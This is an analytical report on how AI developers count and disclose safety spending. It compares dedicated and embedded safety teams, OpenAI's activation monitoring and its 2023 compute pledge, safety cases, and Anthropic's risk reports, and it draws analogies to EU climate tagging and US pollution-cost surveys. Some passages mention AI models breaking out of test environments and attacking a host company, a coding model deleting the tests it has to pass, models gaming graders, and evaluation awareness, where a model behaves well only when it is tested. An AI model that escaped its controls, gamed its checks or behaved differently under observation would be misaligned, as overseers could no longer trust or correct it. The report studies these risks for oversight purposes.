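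*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times report, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release date. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that no further security measures followed. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case is limited evidence about where safety staff should sit, because moving the two employees to another team would not have helped if the same executives still made the decision. An embedded engineer may even be easier to overrule, since her own manager is responsible for the launch.

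### Whose job safety becomes

Another argument for embedding safety work in product teams is that product managers may otherwise leave safety to a well-funded team elsewhere. The cost of monitoring shows how this could happen even in a team that does no safety work of its own.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models that use tools. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, the short unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators report a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring adds about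 20 percent to the inference compute it covers.

Suppose a training team uses 1,000 chip-hours on risky experiments, monitoring them takes another 200, and the safety team has a budget of 500. If monitoring comes out of the safety team's budget, that team has 300 chip-hours left for research. When the training team doubles its work, monitoring rises to 400 and safety research falls to 100. The training team has created more risk and left less compute for studying it, without giving up any of its own. If monitoring comes out of the training team's budget instead, that team has a reason to ask whether each risky experiment is worth the extra compute, and the safety team keeps all 500 chip-hours for research.

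This is a good argument for charging safety costs to the teams that cause them. It does little to weaken the case for a protected research budget, because the training team's payments wouldn't affect that budget. Charging teams this way also requires the company to measure what monitoring costs.

### Safety work that improves products

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that safety and commercial success go together. He told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises the interview). The coding model that deletes tests is an example. It is useless to customers, and a model that cheats whenever it can is dangerous if it later controls something important. A developer would probably record the fix as product work,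 so a separate budget line for safety would omit it.

Safety work and product work do overlap, but there is less reason to worry about the work that is both. If customers pay for reliable models, a developer will improve reliability without outside pressure. The work at risk is the kind customers don't notice, such as research on whether a future model could deceive its developers. A separate line for safety spending that left out the coding repair but included the deception research would understate the total and still show outsiders the part most likely to be cut.

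The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic, in its draft prospectus, warned investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and described the returns on safety investment as unclear. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so the warning may overstate the conflict. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety mostly pays for itself.

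### Results in place of spending

A developer can spend heavily on safety and achieve little. It might hire a hundred researchers but give them only old models to study, or run expensive tests and ignore the findings. Another developer might address the same risks for less money. Ranking the two by spending would put the less effective developer first.

One of Anthropic's goals shows how judging by results could work. In February 2026 the company set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September on its biological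 weapons filters. Anthropic disclosed the goal, the deadline and the test for success, but not the cost. If machines replaced paid testers, the cost might have fallen, and a spending figure would then have shown a decline while the safeguards improved.

Outsiders can also observe some results that a figure for security spending would not show. For example, independent security researchers told Frenkel and colleagues that they had found bugs exposing the internal communications of OpenAI's staff.

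Under this approach, a developer would publish several kinds of document in place of a budget:

| Document | What outsiders learn | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The tests a developer ran on a new model and the weaknesses it found | Problems that appear after release |
| Test results | How a model performed on particular dangerous tasks, or how well its safeguards held | Dangers that nobody tested for |
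| Risk report | The developer's view of the overall danger from its models, updated at intervals | Evidence against the developer's view |
| Incident report | What went wrong, why, and what the developer changed | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Safety case | A structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with the evidence | Uses that the argument does not cover |

Developers also publish their procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, explains how the company assesses and reduces severe risks from the models it releases and some it uses internally. Such documents describe what a developer intends to do, rather than its spending or results.

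### Safety cases for training

Safety cases come from industries where an accident can kill many people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe as a chatbot does not cover the same model with access to a power company's computers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early framework for adapting the method to advanced AI.

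According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for advanced AI typically rely on three kinds of argument: the model is unable to cause a given harm, safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. Capability tests support the first argument, but it gets harder to defend as models improve. The developer must then rely on safeguards or on evidence that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

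OpenAI's September guidelines would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. As Bu describes the process, the training team's argument must cover how training shapes the model, how well the computing environment contains it, and how people and programs monitor it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

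The argument has to stay true while the run continues. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm by its deadline, the system pauses training automatically. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI would pause all the runs that depend on that argument.

This is the best available example of embedded responsibility, and it relies on people outside the training team at every stage. Whoever writes the dissent needs time and access, the head of safety needs staff who can judge the evidence, and somebody has to pay them. A company that spread all its safety staff across product teams would struggle to run this process.

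OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to customers. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

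In Bu's account, OpenAI would open the case to internal oversight bodies and give auditors enough access to verify it, while the public would receive the findings of investigations into serious incidents. A case that stays inside the company may make training safer, but it doesn't give outsiders a substitute for a published spending figure.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about the danger that its models might act against their developers' intentions in important work. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly. Others concern misalignment (goals or behaviour the developer did not intend) and the safeguards that might contain it.

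This structure lets readers find the weak points. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour in most situations. If they did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Its confidence about this danger therefore rests mainly on the belief that such misalignment is absent.

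Anthropic supports that belief with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned, a review of how it trained the current ones, and direct tests of their behaviour. It rates the misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind alone, and as "very unlikely" based on all four together. Combining evidence this way is reasonable if the kinds of evidence have different sources of error. Suppose two tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in five. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 25. But if both fail for the same reason, because the model recognises the tests and behaves well, the chance that both miss it stays at one in five.

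The company lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that behaviour changes suddenly as models grow. Readers could not learn about such specific doubts from a budget, which is a point in favour of judging results.

Anthropic still chooses the claims and most of the evidence. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company plans a report every three to six months but has promised only to "work towards" regular outside review. He concludes that the system depends on trust, because Anthropic can change its safety policy at any time. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did review Anthropic's risk report, questioning its methodology but agreeing that the risk was low.

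Reports on results can also emphasize things other than safety. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company against its charter, and its foreword opens with benefits such as new protein designs and help with an Ebola outbreak. These may be valuable, but they don't show that the models are safe.

### A clean record before a rare disaster

The absence of a disaster is weak evidence when disasters are rare. Let *p* be the chance that a training run causes one. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them safely is

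$$(1-p)^n$$

After 100 safe runs, *p* could still be as high as about 3 percent, because a developer facing that risk would have a 5 percent chance of completing all 100 runs safely. Ruling out a risk above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 safe runs. Models also change from one run to the next, so a record built with weaker models is less informative about stronger ones.

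Older industries faced the same difficulty and learned gradually from accidents. Stelling and colleagues doubt that AI developers can rely on this, because some possible harms are global or irreversible and capabilities may improve before safeguards exist.

Supporters of judging results can reply that small failures are much more common than disasters. OpenAI learned from its long-running model without any catastrophe, and outsiders could follow a count of escapes, false reports by models or missed alarms. But such a count depends on how hard a developer looks. A company that doubled its monitoring might report twice as many incidents while becoming safer, and readers would need figures on its monitoring effort to understand the rise.

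### Tests that developers design

A developer that writes its own tests can choose easy ones, stop early or describe the results generously. The documents that should prevent this are often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. None of the 12 reached 25 percent for stating how much risk the company would accept. Without a stated limit, a developer can see a bad result and then decide that it was good enough.

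The scores also have limits. They measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and the documents have changed since 2025. More encouragingly, a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, according to the study.

The obvious remedy is to let outsiders run or check the tests. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems, although employees may not share certain secrets, such as model designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Such access makes results more credible if the developer does not decide which ones become public. It does not solve evaluation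 awareness, because a model can also detect an outsider's test.

### Cuts that show up years later

Suppose a developer halves its alignment research in January. The models it releases that year use methods its researchers finished earlier, so their test results don't get worse. Two years later, the company trains a model that those methods can't control, and the research that might have produced better methods was never done. Test results would reveal the cut only then, whereas a spending figure would have fallen in the first year. Such a cut could do great harm if safety research does the most good early, as it does in Gan's model.

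Dated goals partly address this. If Anthropic had understaffed its automated red-teaming project, it would probably have missed the deadline, and readers would have known within a year. The company also keeps a public record of changes to its goals, so readers could see if it dropped one. Dated goals work for projects that a developer can plan, but they work badly for open-ended research, where a missed goal may mean only that the problem was hard, and where a developer short of researchers can set easier goals next time.

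Developers cite their effort as evidence to reassure the public. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was increasing the compute devoted to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to The Free Press Journal. This is a claim about spending, which readers can't judge without knowing the amounts before and after. That month OpenAI also said that it was moving safety and alignment workloads into its newly secured computing environments ahead of other work. To do that, it must have been able to identify at least some of its safety jobs.

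## Counting safety work inside mixed teams

A developer that can identify its safety jobs to move them can also add up their cost. This suggests a third view of safety spending, in which much of the work stays in product and training teams but the company still counts it. Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 is the closest example from a leading developer.

Counting safety work in mixed teams as well as dedicated ones would cover the whole company, so managers couldn't hide cuts to safety work in product teams by expanding the safety team. The reliability of the total would depend on how the company counted projects that mix safety with other aims. A job that only tests a model for dangerous skills is easy to count, but a training run that teaches a model both to write better code and to stop cheating is much harder, because both aims use the same chips, data and engineers.

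AI developers have little experience publicly dividing the costs of mixed teams between safety and other work. The European Union has tried a similar division for climate spending and the United States for pollution control, and in both cases mixed projects caused much of the difficulty.

### Four methods

Any count of safety spending multiplies the cost of each project by the share of it that the company treats as safety, and adds up the results:

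$$S = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_kc_k$$

Here *c* is a project's cost and *w* is a share between 0 and 1. The methods differ mainly in how they set *w*.

**Counting only dedicated safety teams** means giving those teams a share of 1 and everyone else a share of 0. The company needs few new records, because each of these costs already belongs to a named team. But the total leaves out all safety work done in other teams, and it can change when the company reorganises. If ten researchers move from the safety team to the team that trains the coding model, the count falls by ten people even if they continue the same research.

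**Tagging** lets a developer count any share of an activity as safety work, such as 40 percent of a training run. It is quick and works for money, staff and compute, but the share may be little more than a guess by someone who wants it to be high.

**Estimating incremental cost** replaces the guess with a comparison between the project and a version without its safety part. For a training run, the company could train two small models, one with the safety tasks and one without, and measure how much more compute the first needs to become as useful as the second. If the safety tasks make the model slightly worse at coding, the compute that restores its coding ability is also a cost of safety. Few companies would pay for their largest run twice to measure the difference, so they would have to extrapolate from small models.

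**Recording staff time** means asking people how they divide their hours. Suppose a company has 40 full-time safety researchers and 200 product engineers who record, on average, 15 percent of their hours as safety work. The engineers add 30 full-time equivalents, for a total of 70. This method counts research that uses little compute, but it depends on people's memory and on how they classify ambiguous work. An engineer who stops a coding agent from deleting the tests it is supposed to pass could record the time as safety work or as an ordinary repair.

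A company could also use hours to set the tags for compute. If a training team spends 30 percent of its time on safety, the company might count 30 percent of the team's chips. That is better than nothing, but safety's share of the hours can be very different from its share of the chips. A safety check that an engineer writes in one afternoon may run on thousands of chips for a month.

### A developer with 1,000 units of compute

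Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of compute in a quarter. Alignment research takes 30 units, dangerous-capability tests take 20, and monitoring takes 100. Another 250 go to training that makes a model both useful and safe. The remaining 600 go to other work, such as serving customers and capability research.

| What the developer counts | Units | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and dangerous-capability tests | 50 | 5% |
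| The same, plus monitoring | 150 | 15% |
| The same, plus the incremental safety cost of the mixed training (25 units) | 175 | 17.5% |
| Research, tests and monitoring, plus 40% of the mixed training | 250 | 25% |
| Research, tests and monitoring, plus all of the mixed training | 400 | 40% |

The developer could defend 5 percent or 25 percent equally well for exactly the same work. Counting monitoring as safety raises the total from 5 to 15 percent. Everything above 15 percent comes from the mixed training alone. Raising the share of that training tagged as safety by 10 percentage points adds 2.5 points to the total, half of what the developer spends on all its research and tests.

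Comparing the cost of training for both aims with the cost of training for each alone narrows the range. Suppose that training the model only to be useful would have cost 225 units, training it only to be safe would have cost 120, and doing both together cost 250. Safety therefore added 25 units to a useful model, and usefulness would have added 130 to a safe one. Together these come to 155. The remaining 95 units are the joint cost, which both aims needed, and no measurement can determine how much of it belongs to safety.

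But the calculation sets limits. Counting fewer than 25 units would omit a cost that exists only because of safety, while counting more than 120 would charge safety more than it would have cost by itself. The developer's safety share must therefore be between 17.5 and 27 percent. A 40 percent tag counts 100 units, which is within the limits of 25 and 120, while counting the training in full would far exceed them. In practice, the upper limit would be difficult to estimate because no developer trains a large model only for safety. It is still a good argument against counting a whole training run as safety spending just because part of the run serves that purpose.

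Keeping the same method every year helps readers see trends, but it doesn't completely solve the problem. Suppose that in the following year the developer halves its alignment research, the work customers are least likely to notice, to 15 units and expands mixed training to 300, with total compute unchanged. With the 40 percent tag, the headline safety share still rises, from 25 to 25.5 percent. A reader who had the separate amounts for research, tests, monitoring and mixed training would see the cut.

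### The European Union's climate tags

The European Union has used tagging on a far larger scale than an AI developer would need. It promised to spend at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget on climate action, but much of this spending was inside farm payments, railways, research grants and regional aid, which mostly had other purposes too. The European Commission, which manages the budget, therefore tagged spending by its expected contribution to climate goals. Spending counted at 100 percent if the expected contribution was significant, 40 percent if it was moderate, and zero if it was insignificant. A €10 million project tagged as moderate added €4 million to the total.

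The Commission valued the method because it was easy to apply and created little paperwork. It had adapted the tags from labels that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses for foreign aid. The OECD meant those labels to indicate climate finance, not measure it exactly.

In 2021 the Commission reported that it had met its target, with €216 billion of climate spending, or 20.1 percent of the budget. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) put the figure at about €144 billion, or 13 percent. The auditors used the same three tags as the Commission, and their disagreement was mostly about which tag each kind of spending should get. They call their estimate indicative, and it also rests on judgement.

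Farming accounted for more than four-fifths of the difference. For one large group of payments to farmers, the Commission assumed that 20 percent of the money made a moderate contribution to climate action. It applied the 40 percent tag to that fifth and so counted 8 percent of the payments, or €17.5 billion. The 20 percent stood in for the penalty that farmers risked if they broke rules on matters such as soil, food safety and animal welfare. The auditors found that actual penalties were much lower and that farmers often received only a warning. They would have counted none of the €17.5 billion. An AI developer could easily build a similar chain of plausible assumptions and arrive at a large number that nobody has checked against the work itself.

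The Commission also tagged similar rail projects inconsistently, at 100 percent in one fund and 40 percent in two others. Using the lower tag throughout would have removed €9.2 billion of the €15.3 billion claimed for rail in the first fund. The European Court of Auditors had examined 17 projects in a measure for village services that carried the 40 percent tag. Ten concerned local roads and two had a link to climate action. Tagging a whole category saves the work of examining each project, but the tag can then be badly wrong for most of them.

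Some of the increase came after the spending had been decided. The Commission applied the next budget period's more generous tags to its main fund for transport and energy links, which raised the fund's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without that revision, the reported share of the whole budget would have been about 19.2 percent, just short of the target. The revised tags may have been defensible, but an organisation that is close to a public target and can still change how it counts has much more reason to look for spending it has undervalued than for spending it has overvalued.

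Most of the reported amounts were also plans or commitments, so some of that money might never have been spent. A developer could similarly overstate its safety spending by reporting all the compute it allocated to safety when researchers used only part of it.

The tags had no negative values, so a new road counted as zero even if it would increase emissions. The French government's version has a tag for harmful spending, which covered 1.7 percent of the national budget. An AI developer's safety total would probably be one-sided too, since it would include the compute used to study a dangerous ability but not subtract the compute used to create it.

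Even a correct total would not have shown whether the spending reduced emissions. About half of the reported climate spending went to agriculture, yet emissions from EU farms had not fallen since 2010.

### Filters and cleaner factories

American factories had no spending target to reach, so the US survey of pollution costs had different problems. Between 1973 and 1994, the Census Bureau asked manufacturers almost every year how much they spent on reducing pollution. It then dropped the survey for budget reasons, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid to revive it for 1999.

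*PACE Survey* (Ross, Gallaher and colleagues, 2004), a review for the agency, explains why some costs were much easier to report than others. A chimney filter is a separate machine with its own invoice, and a factory buys it only to remove pollution that has already formed. A cleaner production process prevents some of the pollution from forming, through different fuel, better equipment or a new product design. It is usually part of a larger project that the company also wanted for other reasons.

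Suppose a steelmaker buys a $10 million furnace that uses less energy and pollutes less than its old one. If the cheapest ordinary furnace would have cost $9 million, the incremental cost of the cleaner process is at most $1 million, before subtracting the value of any energy savings. But the steelmaker may never have priced the ordinary furnace. The survey aimed to capture activities whose primary purpose was to protect the environment, so a furnace bought mainly to make cheaper steel would count as nothing, however much pollution it prevented.

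A primary-purpose rule would work the same way for the invented AI developer. The safety share would be 15 percent if its managers decided that the mixed training was mainly about usefulness and 40 percent if they decided it was mainly about safety, so a small change of opinion about one large project would move the share by 25 percentage points.

Power stations are an even harder case. To meet limits on sulphur pollution, a power company could install a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust gas, or switch to coal that contains less sulphur. The scrubber is a visible expense, but the main type of low-sulphur coal was cheap compared with the coal it replaced, and US shipments of it rose by 67 percent between 1990 and 2000. To find the cost of switching, one would have to compare fuel prices, transport and the efficiency of each plant, and the answer might be close to zero or even a saving. Spending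 is a poor guide to effort in such cases, because the cheaper solution to the same problem looks like a smaller commitment.

In AI development, monitoring resembles the filter because it is an extra system that catches bad behaviour after a model has produced it. Training a model to behave well resembles the cleaner process because it prevents some of that behaviour and is part of a project the company needs anyway. If a developer relied less on monitors because its training had improved, a count of separable costs would show a fall in safety spending even though safety had become part of how the company builds models. Supporters of embedded work therefore have a fair complaint about any count that covers only separable costs.

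Even a filter costs more than its purchase price. A scrubber reduces a boiler's maximum output and increases the fuel it needs. Ross and colleagues cite an analysis of 55 steel mills in which each additional dollar of visible environmental cost was associated with a $9 to $10 increase in total cost. Another study of steel mills estimated the productivity loss at $3.28 per dollar of environmental cost. Research on oil refineries around Los Angeles suggested instead that investment in pollution control had made them more productive. Economists who used the survey for years could not agree on whether it overstated or understated the true cost.

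The survey's results also depended heavily on how its questions were worded. For 1999, the agency narrowed "pollution abatement" to the treatment of pollution and asked about prevention, recycling and disposal separately. Becker and Shadbegian (2004), in *A Change of PACE*, made the figures as comparable as possible and still found that manufacturers' environmental spending was 27 percent lower than in 1994, and 60 percent lower in the petroleum industry. They attribute much of the fall to the survey itself, including vague instructions and limited checking of the answers.

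Respondents also left 57 percent of the data fields blank from 1988 to 1992, and the published totals counted each blank as zero. Some of those factories probably did spend nothing, while others didn't know how much they had spent. A developer that added up figures from its teams would face the same ambiguity, and should record "not known" separately from "none". The survey also missed research that companies paid for at headquarters, because it went to individual plants.

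Before a new version of a survey on U.S. manufacturers' environmental spending went out in 2006, its designers tested whether factories could answer it. *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing* (Becker and Shadbegian, 2007) reports that factories found it easier to give one total and divide it by percentages than to fill in a grid of separate amounts. This is encouraging for tagging, but people will also readily give a percentage without having measured anything. When a trial version asked what percentage of the costs concerned hazardous pollutants, the common answers included 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent as well as 50 and 100. The researchers suspected that many respondents had ignored the definition supplied, and the final version dropped the question.

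The trial also allowed a comparison of 444 factories that had answered in both 1994 and 2004. Their reported running costs for pollution control were about a fifth lower in 2004, after adjusting for inflation. That could have been a real decline, but Becker and Shadbegian thought unclear instructions might have led factories to omit costs they used to include. They recommended longer lists of what to count, and worked examples for difficult ideas such as incremental cost.

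For an AI developer, the most useful part of the redesign was a check on 18 factories that had volunteered to fill in an early draft. An engineer and an economist toured each factory and made their own estimate to compare with its answer. A developer could ask engineers from another team to estimate the safety share of 20 mixed projects without seeing the official tags. If their estimates were far from the tags, the company would know that its total was unreliable before publishing anything or paying for outside assurance.

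### Figures from OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI has come close to publishing an incremental cost for its new monitoring, giving an overhead of about 20 percent on the inference compute that the monitoring covers. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent of compute that the company pledged to safety research in 2023.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system covers reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as the company's Sol uses tools. It also covers all tool use by Astra, a stronger model. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially by type of work, so 20 percent is a rough average. Outsiders can't convert that figure into a share of the company's total compute without knowing how much compute it monitors.

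At OpenAI's rate, the invented developer's 100 units of monitoring would correspond to 500 units of monitored inference, more than half of everything else it runs. If it monitored only 200 units, the overhead would be 40, and research, tests and monitoring together would make up 9 percent of its compute instead of 15. The base of the percentage can also mislead. An overhead of 100 on 500 units is 20 percent of the monitored work, but about 17 percent of the 600 units that the work and its monitoring use together.

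An overhead of this kind is fairly easy to measure, because a company can compare a job's compute use with the monitor on and off. The cost of OpenAI's other security changes was harder to measure. The company says that they took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figures for either. These costs and delays resemble the boiler's lost output, since the safeguard causes them but they appear in someone else's results. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend to bill customers for the monitoring.

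Microsoft has published a figure for staff time, though it covers cybersecurity, not AI safety. In November 2023 the company began a company-wide effort to make its products and systems more secure. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) put the work up to September 2024 at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. This is good evidence that a very large company can at least produce a total for work of this kind.

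It is less clear what the total means. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) described the effort since the start as 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is 374,000 months of work, which would average about 22,000 engineers over the roughly 17 months the initiative had been running. Alternatively, the company may have repeated its figure from September, when the initiative was almost 11 months old, and left out the work since. In November 2025 Microsoft gave the equivalent of 35,000 engineers. The three numbers look like a steady or slightly growing commitment, but readers can't be sure unless each one covers a stated period and the same kinds of work.

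Security also has a mild form of the joint-cost problem. Microsoft would protect its products to some extent even if it cared only about sales, so customers would presumably have demanded much of the 34,000 engineers' work anyway. Even a full count of the engineers can't show how many more people worked on security because the company had made it a priority, which is closer to what a reader of a safety commitment wants to know.

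### Capability research under a safety label

If reporting high safety spending brings a developer praise or keeps it within the law, its managers will be tempted to relabel other projects as safety work. The European Commission added €10 billion to its reported climate spending in this way when it revised the figures for its transport and energy fund, without changing any railways.

An AI developer would have more room for such revisions because safety and capability work often do overlap. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was applying its alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning. It was improving the models that score behaviour so that they would detect unsafe actions, training its systems to be more honest about what they had done, and discouraging them from exploiting faulty graders. This is safety work by any ordinary definition, but it should also produce a better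 coding assistant. If OpenAI had been tagging those training runs as 10 percent safety, it could now raise the tag to 30 or 60 percent with a good explanation, and an outsider would struggle to say which number was too high.

Better records would help distinguish safety research from capability research, a problem Gan raises. They would not remove the overlap between the two, because a project can serve both aims even when it is described honestly and completely.

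An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), looked at the same confusion in test results. It measured the general capability of dozens of AI models and checked whether the more capable ones also scored better on tests that researchers used to measure safety. On many of the tests, they did. A developer could therefore train a larger model in the usual way and present its higher "safety" score as progress on safety. The paper calls this safetywashing and argues that safety research should aim at goals that researchers can measurably separate from general improvements in capability.

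For a spending count, the study's argument would mean excluding work whose only safety benefit comes from making the model better at everything. That is reasonable in the clearest cases, such as an ordinary training run that happens to produce a model that makes fewer factual mistakes. But applied strictly, the rule would also exclude some valuable research. A method that helps people check a model's work might make the model both safer and more capable, and its appeal to customers doesn't reduce the safety benefit. The study also examined test scores for models that are now old, so it can't be used to estimate how much relabelling happens in budgets.

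The AI Futures Project's more recent remedy is to make companies publish the research they count as safety work. This works for a new training method, which a company can write up and release. It works less well for the 250 units of mixed training, because most of them go into running the process on a particular model and produce little that a company could publish.

Incremental cost protects better there, because describing a project's aims generously does not change it. The invented developer's mixed training run contributes 25 units by this test, whether its managers call it a product or a safety measure. They could still exaggerate the estimate by assuming an implausibly cheap version without the safety part, but they would have to describe that version, and an engineer who knew the work could dispute it.

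Tags will probably remain necessary, because a company can't run a comparison for every project. A developer that uses them can make relabelling visible by reporting the old and new figures together. If the Commission had reported its transport and energy fund at both €11 billion and €21 billion and explained the change, readers could have judged whether the European Union had met its target.

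## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A year later, it described the same promise as covering safety work across the whole company. It didn't state the amount of compute either time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI was spending more on safety or only counting more of its existing work. This is the best-documented safety spending pledge that outsiders could not check, although much of the evidence about what happened inside the company comes from anonymous sources.

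### The wording of July 2023

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July. The company was starting a team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence, an AI system vastly smarter than humans.

The announcement mentions the compute twice. It first says OpenAI is starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it says the compute is for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years, and that OpenAI expects many teams to contribute. It also says the new team's work is in addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias.

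Compute mattered more to this team than to most because it planned to build an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research and then run it on a very large scale. Most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Leike told the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the team had about 20 people and would probably not exceed a hundred within the four years. With the pledge, OpenAI assured the team that it would have the compute to run the automated researcher if they built it.

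Leike also said that OpenAI chose 20 percent because the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but a much larger one would have made people doubt that OpenAI could keep the promise and still train leading models. Nobody seems to have derived the figure from an estimate of what the research needed. When Filan asked whether the team would keep the same proportion as OpenAI acquired more compute, Leike said that it depended on how things went, and that the team might need less than the pledged amount or might have to ask for more.

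He was clearer about "secured to date", which he said meant all the compute OpenAI could use at the time plus all it had already ordered. In another interview that summer, with Rob Wiblin of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, the team might develop a method, and another team that was good at large training runs might then use much of the compute to scale it up.

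### How much compute 20 percent could mean

Some people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all of OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and referred to compute the company "has secured over the next four years". Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its compute, but later asked Leike about the difference.

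The readings differ greatly for a company whose compute is growing quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 1 unit of compute by July 2023 and used 1, 3, 9 and 27 units in the following four years, or 40 in total. Twenty percent of the compute secured by July 2023 would be 0.2 units, while 20 percent of the compute used over the four years would be 8 units.

| What OpenAI promised | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all 40 units |
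|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the original unit, in equal parts | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the original unit, mostly at the end | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| An amount equal to a fifth of the original unit, every year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2% |
| A fifth of each year's compute | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 20% |

In the top two rows, the compute secured in 2023 is a fixed quantity that OpenAI could use up. In the third, it is a set of chips, a fifth of which is used for alignment year after year. Both interpretations fit the announcement. The bottom row doesn't, because "to date" limits the pledge to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. A reader who missed those two words would have the bottom row in mind, which amounts to 40 times as much compute as the top row.

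Leike's definition of "secured" could also change the result. If the original unit covered only chips already running and OpenAI had ordered another 2 units' worth, the base would be 3 units, and the smallest version of the pledge would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 units.

The schedule matters just as much for checking the pledge. In the second row, OpenAI provides almost nothing for three years, then meets the pledge by providing 0.17 units in the fourth, about 0.6 percent of that year's compute. On that reading, nobody could show before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken the pledge, however little compute the team had received.

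### What the team reportedly received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, Fortune, May 2024) is the fullest account of the team's compute and drew on about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute and instead gave the team a much smaller amount through its regular compute budget, which it reassessed every quarter. All of them said that the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023.

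Between budget meetings, researchers could also ask for extra chips, which OpenAI called "flex" compute. According to the same people, the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

One person said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. According to this person, the team the pledge was supposed to help did not know whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

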